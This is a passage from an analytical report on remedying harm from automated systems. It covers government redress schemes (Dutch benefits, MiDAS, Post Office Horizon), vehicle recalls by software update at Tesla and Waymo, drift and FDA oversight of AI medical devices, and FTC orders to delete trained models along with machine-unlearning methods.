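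In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of about 230 families and called for compensation. But the country's highest administrative court kept upholding the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. In 2020, the data protection authority found that the use of nationality was unlawful. A parliamentary inquiry described an unprecedented injustice that December, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

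About 69,500 parents applied for redress before applications closed at the end of 2023, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication service. Parents who pass a quick first check receive €30,000, and officials then review the whole case to see whether they should get more (Ergin and Palmen, 2025, *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, an exchange between an MP and the responsible minister). The redress office had finished nearly all of these reviews by the end of 2025. Recognised victims had received an average of €40,400 by that stage, according to a minister's letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

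The budget for the whole operation is €11.3 billion, according to government answers published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Even if every applicant had qualified and received the average payment, these payments would total only €2.8 billion. The rest of the budget covers further damages, debt relief, payments to victims' children and the cost of running the operation.

### Michigan's MiDAS

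In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a $52 million computer system that compared benefit claims with employers' wage records. It could spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks, much as Robodebt averaged a year's wages. When the figures disagreed, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud and impose a penalty of up to four times the supposed overpayment. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that no human checked these conclusions.

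The agency stopped the automatic findings in 2015, after lawsuits and complaints. A review it completed in 2017 found that MiDAS had made 40,195 fraud findings without any human involvement, and that 85% of them were wrong. Where staff had taken some part, 44% of 22,589 findings were wrong, which suggests that a cursory human check is a weak safeguard. The agency refunded about $21 million.

Those refunds did not compensate people for lost homes or bankruptcies. A class action filed in 2015 sought damages, and in October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million. The judge approved the settlement in January 2024, with payments due within weeks, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). A little over 3,000 people shared the money, according to Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement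 Granted Final Approval*, although the agency had initially estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000. Michigan's Supreme Court had held that people must notify the state within six months of losing their money, and most missed that deadline before anyone established that MiDAS was at fault.

The same agency later ordered people to repay benefits before it had dealt with their appeals. It agreed to a separate $55 million settlement over this. *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (Ferguson, 2025) reported the final approval in May 2025.

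### Comparing the methods of redress

The Horizon inquiry found that individual reviews of postmasters' claims were slow and often inaccurate, although reviewing each case should give the most accurate result when losses vary so much. One postmaster may have covered a £200 shortfall while another lost a business and went to prison. In 2025, 314 shortfall claims that the Post Office had received by November 2020 were still unsettled. Some claimants who rejected a first offer later received an offer more than £100,000 higher, so people who accepted the first offer may have got much less than they were due.

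In the Netherlands, the full review added nothing to the €30,000 minimum payment for about 60% of recognised victims, though it gave those parents an account of what had happened to them. The government could probably have saved years by offering the minimum as a final settlement and reviewing only the cases of parents who asked for more.

Britain moved towards that approach in September 2023, when it offered £600,000 each to people whose convictions the courts had overturned. During 2024 it offered £75,000 each to postmasters without convictions. Anyone who thought they had lost more could ask for an assessment instead. The schemes had paid £499 million by November 29, 2024, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 29 November 2024* (2024). That was about £9 million a month since the shortfall scheme opened in May 2020. In the 20 months after November 2024, they paid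 about £58 million a month. More than 9,300 people in the shortfall scheme have now taken the flat sum, for a total of £704 million.

Paying claims faster made the awards less accurate. Of the 2,424 claims the shortfall scheme had settled by July 2024, about 1,800 were for less than £75,000, and the government offered to top those up to that amount. The inquiry's chair thought some of the original awards had been too low, but was inclined to think that many people now received more than they had lost. The flat offer also attracted about 5,000 new claimants by the following spring. The chair doubted that so many people would have waited four years to claim if they had lost anywhere near £75,000.

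Whether a flat payment wastes money depends on what an assessment would have cost. It is the cheaper option if

true loss > flat payment − cost of assessing the claim

The quarterly figures in *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) give a rough idea of that cost. Each amount per claim below is a scheme's bill for lawyers and experts, on both sides, divided by its number of claims.

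| Who the scheme is for | How it mostly pays | Lawyers and experts, per claim | As a share of redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postmasters with shortfalls | £75,000 or assessment | £7,000 | 10% |
| Members of the 2019 lawsuit without convictions | £75,000 or assessment | £62,000 | 13% |
| People whose convictions the courts overturned | Assessment, later £600,000 | £221,000 | 36% |
| People whose convictions Parliament quashed | £600,000 | £35,000 | 6% |

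If assessing a claim costs £62,000, a flat payment of £75,000 saves the government money when the claimant lost more than £13,000. If assessment costs £7,000, the flat payment saves money only when the loss is above £68,000. The higher estimate comes from unusually complicated claims, and the lower one is an average that includes thousands of flat payments needing little legal work. The cost of assessing an ordinary claim is probably between the two, so the government may have overpaid less than the inquiry's figures suggest. The inquiry's chair also feared that the growing bill for flat payments would make officials less generous to people with large, genuine losses.

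Overturning convictions by statute was the fastest way to clear people's names. Courts began quashing Horizon convictions in December 2020, but each appeal needed its own evidence, and only 111 people qualified for redress by that route. In January 2024 a television drama about the postmasters caused a public outcry. In May Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions together, and the Scottish Parliament passed its own. By April 2025 all 360 people who had claimed under the new redress scheme had accepted £600,000 each, and nearly all had been paid within a year of its launch.

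The law may have cleared a few people who had stolen, because nobody looked at the evidence in each case. Ministers accepted that risk and required claimants to sign a statement that they were innocent. The law also excluded about 100 subpostmasters whom the benefits department had prosecuted separately. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that reviews of those cases were still dragging on. Legislators also have good reason to be wary of overruling courts, so this remedy suits cases where one common fault has undermined a whole group of convictions.

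A class settlement can cover hundreds of thousands of people in one agreement, as in Australia. But claimants may have to settle before they know what officials knew. That happened with both Robodebt and Horizon, and both governments later had to pay the same groups again. Class actions also have the same limits as ordinary lawsuits, which is why so few of MiDAS's victims shared in Michigan's $20 million.

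### What made redress fast or slow

Refunds were quickest where the government already had a list of the people it had harmed. Australia's welfare department knew which debts it had based on averaging and how much each person had repaid, so it could return most of the money without asking people to claim it. The Post Office had no such list. In 2020 it expected a few hundred shortfall claims, but it had received 2,523 by that November and 14,609 by July 2026. For months after the claims scheme opened, the Post Office could not make offers because nobody had decided who would fund them.

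Missing records caused further delay. Suspended postmasters often lost access to their branch accounts, and the Post Office was slow to hand over documents. Its advisory panels therefore agreed to accept a claimant's evidence unless something contradicted it, a sensible response to a problem the Post Office had partly created. In the Netherlands, the finance ministry was still reporting to parliament in March 2026 on its efforts to give parents their files (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

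Robodebt and MiDAS did so much harm partly because they made people prove their innocence, and redress schemes can also put too much of the burden of proof on victims. Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, a foundation that helps Dutch parents claim further damages, says its costs are higher than planned partly because the ministry asks for so much documentary proof. In Britain, only 9% of surveyed shortfall claimants had taken legal advice before preparing their claims, and the Post Office did not explain in writing that they could claim for knock-on losses until four months after the scheme opened. Many claimants probably left out losses they could have recovered.

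In *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (Department for Business and Trade, October 2025), the government gave claimants three months after a first assessed offer to take the flat sum instead, which makes it much safer to ask for an assessment. The government also agreed to fund legal advice for people who want to appeal after accepting a flat payment, but not for everyone before they choose between the flat sum and an assessment.

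The inquiry's chair also objected to the Post Office judging claims against itself. Post Office staff decided who was eligible, and independent panels could only recommend an amount, although the Post Office never offered less than they recommended. The inquiry blamed very substantial delays on the decision to run three separate schemes, and called for a permanent public body to handle redress whenever a public authority causes harm. In September 2026, the Public Accounts Committee's *System failure in govt compensation schemes* made the same recommendation. In the committee's survey of people who had used government compensation schemes, 76% found the claims process distressing or retraumatising. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer the survey, but the inquiry had heard similar evidence.

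Such a body has to exist before the next scandal to be much use. By early 2023 the inquiry's chair favoured a single independent scheme in principle, but decided against recommending one because rebuilding the existing schemes would have delayed payments further. The government promised to decide on a permanent body by summer 2026 but had not announced a decision when the committee reported that September.

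## Cars and medical devices run by software: recall by update, from 2015

Michigan could stop MiDAS's automatic fraud findings everywhere at once because the state ran the software. Carmakers gained a similar power when cars began installing software over the internet. In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two security researchers took control of a Jeep remotely, and it mailed owners USB sticks with the repair. That October, Tesla used a download to add Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to cars that customers had already bought.

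A software update that fixes a safety defect is still a recall under American law. The manufacturer files the same report with NHTSA as for any other recall, and writes to the cars' owners unless it owns the cars. The filing is useful because it makes the company describe the defect and the repair in public, though Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has complained that the word "recall" is out of date.

### How an update changes a recall

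Companies usually test an update, install it on a few vehicles, check for problems and then install it on the rest. The owner of a private car normally has to agree to the installation, but a robotaxi company owns its cars and can update all of them without asking anyone.

Completion rates are much higher for recalls done by software update. Tesla had updated 98% of the cars in its 2023 Autopilot recall by the fifth quarterly report, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The usual rate for major manufacturers is 61%, according to the agency's earlier figures. When an update reaches nearly every car, the harm it prevents depends mostly on whether the repair works. An update that reaches 99% of cars but works in only half of them would prevent about 50% of the harm still to come (0.99 × 0.5). A workshop repair that reaches 61% of cars and works in 90% of them would prevent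 about 55% (0.61 × 0.9).

Confirming that a repair has worked is harder for driving software than for an airbag. Once a mechanic has replaced a bad inflator with a good one, that defect is gone. Software that misread a road layout may, after an update, pass every test its engineers devise and still fail at the next unusual junction. By the rule of three, if a fault used to occur once in 100,000 trips, the fleet must make about 300,000 trips without a recurrence before anyone can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen.

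Some faults are narrow enough for regulators to close an investigation after a software update. In June 2026 NHTSA closed its analysis of power-steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas after the company sent out a fix for voltage irregularities (Quartz, 2026). The agency also closed a probe of a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla by phone (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). Tesla had updated that software too, but the agency also considered that the roughly 100 reported crashes happened at low speed and injured nobody.

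### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot steers the car within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. NHTSA investigated what happened when drivers did not, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). After two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on December 12, 2023. In its filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

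NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the update's five parts. Tesla enlarged the warning text on two models and moved it closer to the driver's line of sight. It monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on, and made the attention checks stricter off highways near traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.

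The remaining part dealt with drivers who did not realise that automatic steering had stopped. On the original setting, nudging the wheel could cancel automatic steering while cruise control kept the car moving at speed. Tesla added an option to turn on Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With that option, nudging the wheel cancels both functions, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is more likely to realise what has happened.

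Tesla had updated 90% of the cars by the end of March 2024 and 99% by the end of 2025. About 24,000 remained. Tesla did not report any cars as scrapped or exported, so some of these may no longer exist.

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy is adequate. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path; in six, it lost grip on a slippery road; and in five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automated steering. NHTSA's test centre had also covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when warnings began between the old and new software. The one-pull option was off by default on cars already sold, but drivers could change the setting while driving.

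The 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed. Autopilot might have caused many more without it, and a count of crashes is hard to interpret without knowing how far the cars had driven. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the update. From those figures it could estimate

effectiveness = 1 − (crashes per mile with the update / crashes per mile without it)

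If crashes fell from 40 to 30 per billion miles, for example, the update would have prevented a quarter of them. The comparison could still mislead if the drivers who installed the update early were also more careful. The covered-camera test avoids that problem because it compares the software directly, though only for drivers the camera cannot see.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla had sent out separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes without including them in the recall. Tesla had updated nine cars in ten in less than four months, but the agency appears not to have announced a result by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query.

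### Robotaxis: Cruise and Waymo

A driverless taxi has no driver to misuse the system, so the company is responsible for everything the car does. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made one of the first important robotaxi recalls. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and updated their software so that they would stay still after such a crash. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. The repair did not restore regulators' trust, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

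Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now carries passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its recall filings are unusually informative about how a company corrects a fleet it controls. Its Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive or order an urgent software change. A separate Safety Board decides whether the problem requires a recall, often after the correction is in place.

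In 2025, a Waymo software update caused a fault around school buses, and the company fixed it in every affected car before the recall began. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on September 22. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

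It is much less clear that the repair worked. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has been looking into cases in Austin, Texas, from January 2026. On November 9 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo reported no collisions from the original fault, but police had issued 12 citations for it.

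Waymo's next recall followed an incident on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but did not stop. The same day, Waymo applied an interim remedy to all 3,791 affected cars, using weather-based controls and altered maps to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) was filed in May. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing that remedy.

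An interim remedy of this kind is one of the best features of recall by update. Owners of cars with Takata airbags waited months or years for parts with the dangerous airbags still in place, whereas Waymo reduced the risk within hours by giving up some trips. The restriction costs the company money for as long as it lasts, which gives it an incentive to finish the permanent repair, but also to lift the restriction too early.

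### Waymo on closed freeways

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones shows how hard that decision can be. The dates up to July come from the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and its July 2 amendment.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | On six occasions in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
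| From April 20 | The Field Safety Committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until Waymo improves how it learns of closures and responds to them |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| May 19 | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again, until engineers find and address the causes |
| June 8 | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
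| June 12 | Waymo reports the defect, covering 3,871 cars |
| June 16 | Software updates begin |
| June 25 | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| June 29 | All cars capable of driverless operation have the new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 9 | Another three |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files two new recalls |

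Waymo said the spring incidents happened because its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave so much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards that it steered the car into the closed lane. A Bay Area couple said their Waymo had sped through a work zone with police following it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

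The June update was meant to address both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, changed their priority and made a car slow down if it might already be in one. Waymo told NHTSA in the July amendment that it had also improved its information about planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

All 11 autumn incidents happened at least three months after Waymo had finished installing that remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes the count from the new recall documents. On November 5, three of the cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles said in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately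 slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

The department concluded that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones despite the corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). California's order applied only within the state, but Waymo paused driverless freeway trips everywhere. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Before the cars can return, the department wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

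Each of the two November recalls covers 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. On November 30, Waymo was still working on a permanent repair, and the freeway pause was the interim remedy. The other concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

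The June remedy did not solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. Comparing the 13 incidents in April and May with the 11 in the autumn would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. The fleet had also grown. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recalls included the sixth, so some of the later incidents may have involved cars outside the June recall.

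The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on each of two days in November. All the cars run much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. This violates the rule of three's assumption that failures are independent. Several cars could enter the same work zone in one night after months without trouble, so a quiet summer was weaker evidence of safety than the mileage would suggest.

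NHTSA requires the usual progress reports on the construction-zone recall, which give the number of vehicles repaired. Waymo had repaired every vehicle before the first report was due, so a count of incidents after the repair would be far more useful.

By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Fortune reported that November. The company has an interest in the result and chose the comparison, but a difference that large would be hard to explain entirely by favourable assumptions.

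The analysis does not resolve California's concern, however. A count of injury crashes would leave out the closed-lane incidents, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them. The average also does not show what could happen if a car drives at speed among road workers. Waymo's cars may well be safer than human drivers overall and still be unsafe near freeway construction. Restricting them to other roads keeps most of the benefit while engineers work on the problem.

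### Medical software and drift

Waymo's school-bus fault appeared when the company changed its software. Medical software can also get worse without an update because of drift, a fall in a model's accuracy as patients or medical practice change.

Suppose a model is trained to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a hospital where doctors order a certain blood test only for patients who worry them. The model learns to treat the order itself as a warning sign. If the hospital later tests everyone on admission, false alarms will rise although the patients are no sicker. If 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and the model flags 56 of them, along with 10% of the other 930 patients, 38% of its alerts are correct. If it flags 20% of those 930 instead, only 23% are correct, and staff have more reason to ignore the alerts.

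The best-known case is a sepsis prediction model from Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outside researchers published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model missed 67% of those cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

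Wong and colleagues also measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. It did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% reported in Epic's documentation. Epic disputed the study, arguing in part that hospitals need to adjust the model to their own patients. That may well be right, but it is also a reason to test the model at each hospital before doctors rely on its alerts.

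The Michigan test found that the model performed poorly when moved from one setting to another, but it did not measure drift, which requires a comparison over time. The same hospital experienced drift in April 2020, when the pandemic changed its mix of patients and the model raised so many false alerts that the hospital switched it off. Finlayson and colleagues describe the episode in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

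*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 41 papers on evaluation and reported that few health AI systems had gone through adequate outside testing. It recommended that developers first test a system on patient records held back from training, then on records from another hospital or another period, and finally observe it on live data from several hospitals. Testing on records from another period can reveal drift that has already happened, but only continued monitoring can catch drift that begins after release.

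### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it helps to diagnose or treat disease, with some exceptions. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, August 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 to the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had been recalled a total of 182 times, most commonly because of a diagnostic or measurement error.

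About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that many faults were present from the start and better testing might have caught them. But the figure probably overstates how often recalls come early, because many of the devices were too new to have been recalled late.

Recalls of AI-enabled devices were concentrated among those whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test of performance on patients or their data. Many devices can reach the American market without such a test because the manufacturer only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Missing validation is a plausible cause of early recalls, but company size may also matter. Publicly traded companies accounted for more than 90% of the recalls but only about half of the devices, and large companies may sell more units and receive more complaints.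 A recall can also concern a part of the device unrelated to AI.

A recall is easier to complete for software than for an implant such as the ASR hip, because a manufacturer can often update a hospital's system remotely. But the hospital may want to test a new version before installing it, and an update cannot correct a doctor's earlier misreading of a scan. Somebody has to find the affected patients and review their results.

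### Approving future updates in advance

Regulators have an awkward choice with software that needs regular changes. Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer must apply to the FDA again before significantly changing an authorised device, and the review can take months. A company that finds its model drifting might have to leave the weaker version in use while it waits. But if it could change the model freely, the device in use would soon differ from the one the FDA had authorised.

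Congress offered a way round this in December 2022 by letting the FDA approve predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer submits a plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the two together. Under the FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make, such as retraining a model on scans from a new type of machine. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and what performance the new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

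The company can release a later update without another application only if the update follows the plan and passes the tests. The plan cannot change what the device is for, so a company could not use it to turn software that detects strokes into software that detects tumours.

The main argument for these plans is that they let a company respond to drift as soon as it has a tested replacement. They also make the company decide in advance what counts as an acceptable result, when it has less reason to choose a convenient standard. This is close to what Collingridge wanted from a correctable technology, because the manufacturer plans for error before hospitals depend on the product.

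The main objection is that the FDA approves a method for updating a model without seeing the updated model. The manufacturer tests its own update, and repeated tests on the same data can make a model look better than it is, because developers fit the model to the test. A plan also cannot make up for weak evidence in the original application. If nobody checked the first version on patients, showing that the second version is at least as good proves little. A manufacturer may also fail to foresee what an update will do. In Waymo's August 2025 release, a change to how the software predicted traffic had an effect near school buses that the company had not expected.

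Such plans seem worth having for narrow changes that a company can test against reliable diagnoses. They are harder to justify where the correct diagnosis is uncertain or takes years to confirm. In either case, somebody has to keep measuring how the device performs after the update.

The FDA has so far worked on that measurement mostly through advice and consultation. In January 2025 it published draft guidance encouraging manufacturers to explain how they would monitor an AI device's performance after release. That September it asked hospitals, manufacturers and others how they detect drift, what data they use and what makes them intervene, with comments due by December 1. The request imposed no new duty to monitor.

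Manufacturers often lack the information they need to tell whether their software is working well. Waymo can see when one of its cars enters a closed lane, because it owns the car and receives its data. A company that sells software for reading scans may never learn whether it read a scan correctly, because the results of later tests are in the hospital's records. The hospital may not have the staff to analyse those results, and a small hospital may see too few cases to notice a decline in the software's accuracy. A shared network like Sentinel could help if its records also showed which version of the software each patient's doctor had used.

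In January 2026 the FDA also revised its guidance on software that advises doctors, leaving more of this software outside device regulation. Makers of the software left outside can update it without asking the agency, so they do not need a change control plan. Hospitals that use it will have to do more of the checking themselves.

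## Deleting trained models and the problem of downloaded copies, from 2019

Some faults in AI begin with the training data. A company may have used customers' photos without permission, or collected children's details illegally. Deleting the data does not change any model the company has already trained on it.

In training, a computer gives the model an example, measures the error in its output and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. It repeats this for millions or billions of examples. The finished parameters keep working without the examples, just as shredding a list of people's heights does not change their average height.

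Removing one person from an average is simple. If 100 people have an average height of 170 cm and one of them is 190 cm tall, the average of the other 99 is (17,000 − 190)/99, or about 169.8 cm. Nobody can reliably remove a training example from a large neural network this way, because each adjustment during training depended on parameters that all the earlier examples had shaped. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, describes the data's influence as spread throughout the model. It argues that a company allowed to keep the model also keeps most of what it gained by breaking the law.

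### Orders to delete models

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began ordering companies to delete models as well as data. Its first target was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used a Facebook app to obtain data about tens of millions of people. The FTC's *Final Order* required the company to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came even partly from them, and to name everybody it had shared the data with. Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed and did not oppose the order, so the case was a poor test of the remedy. According to the FTC's opinion, separate settlements also required Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app, and Alexander Nix, the consultancy's former chief executive, to destroy such algorithms.

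Everalbum was still in business. It ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used customers' photos to develop face recognition, which it sold to other companies under a different name, according to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to delete photos from deactivated accounts and, unless the customer consented, the numbers it had computed to describe each face. The company also had to delete every model developed even partly from customers' biometric data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this an "important course correction", because earlier settlements had let companies keep such models.

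In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy models built with children's health information, which they had collected without parents' permission. Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The companies also paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC's case went beyond how the company got its data, because the agency also alleged that the system had wrongly flagged innocent customers. Retraining the system on lawfully collected photos might not have fixed that, so the order also banned Rite Aid from using the technology. The FTC said the company had to tell third parties to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

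| Company | Date of final order | Deadline for deleting models | Another main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | November 2019 | 10 days after the order took effect | Name everyone who received the data |
| Everalbum | May 2021 | 90 days | Get consent before using biometric data for face recognition |
| WW and Kurbo | March 2022 | 90 days | Pay $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid | February 2024 | 45 days | Stop using facial recognition in its shops for five years |

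In all four cases the main evidence of deletion was the company's own sworn statement. The FTC could demand records from Everalbum on ten days' notice and interview staff who agreed to talk, but the order did not require an outside audit. A year later the company, now called Paravision, told the FTC in a single sentence that it had confirmed the deletions on time. It added that nothing it sold had been trained on Ever's data. It also said its face recognition ranked among the best in the world, so the business had apparently survived the order.

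Executives have good reason not to lie in a sworn statement, since perjury is a crime, but even an honest executive may not know about every copy of a model. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that people can copy a model's parameters quickly, and that further training can make a descendant hard to recognise. An inspector can open a dashboard to check whether a mechanic replaced an airbag, but there is no comparable way to show that nobody kept a copy of a model.

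### Whether deletion goes too far

The FTC's wording covers any model that used unlawful data "in whole or in part". Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and argues that it can be grossly disproportionate. Suppose a company trains a model on a billion photos and took 1,000 of them unlawfully. Those 1,000 may have made no noticeable difference, but the company would have to destroy the whole model. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to ask how blameworthy the company was, who would suffer from the deletion and whether a milder remedy would be enough.

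*Position* raises the opposite worry, that companies will break the law whenever the likely penalty costs less than a licence. This applies well to Everalbum, which built the product it sold from its customers' photos. It is less persuasive for a general-purpose model whose training data included a few stray records, because deleting the model would mostly punish the people who rely on it. In that case, a fine and a duty to leave the records out of the next version would probably be enough.

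The legal basis is also thin. No statute specifically provided for model deletion, and no court had ruled on it when Wilf-Townsend wrote. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use one of its main powers to make companies hand over past profits. According to a review in Jotwell, Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion could survive that ruling because it controls what a company does in future rather than taking its money.

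The FTC now seems reluctant to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that on March 30, 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained open. Neither that day's settlement with the dating company OkCupid nor a $10 million settlement with Disney required any deletion. The agency also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it found that possible misuse did not justify a sweeping ban, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action*. But the FTC still required data deletion in a 2026 order, which gave an education-technology company 90 days to comply, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

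In 2014, OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition business, without telling the users or limiting what Clarifai could do with them. The FTC could not fine OkCupid for this kind of first offence, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody knows whether licensed or derived versions survive elsewhere.

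### How unlearning works

Unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular data from a model without discarding the model. The surest method is to train a new model without those data, but this can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Exact unlearning methods reduce the cost by preparing for deletions before training starts.

*Machine Unlearning*, a paper by Bourtoule and colleagues, describes the best-known method. The developer divides the data at random into, say, 20 equal shards and notes which shard holds each record. It trains a separate model on each shard, then combines the 20 models' answers, for example by majority vote. To delete a record, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains that one model, which takes about a twentieth of the original work. The other 19 models were not trained on the record, so they need no correction.

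The saving shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. With S shards and k records to delete at random, the expected share of the work that the developer must repeat is

share retrained = 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

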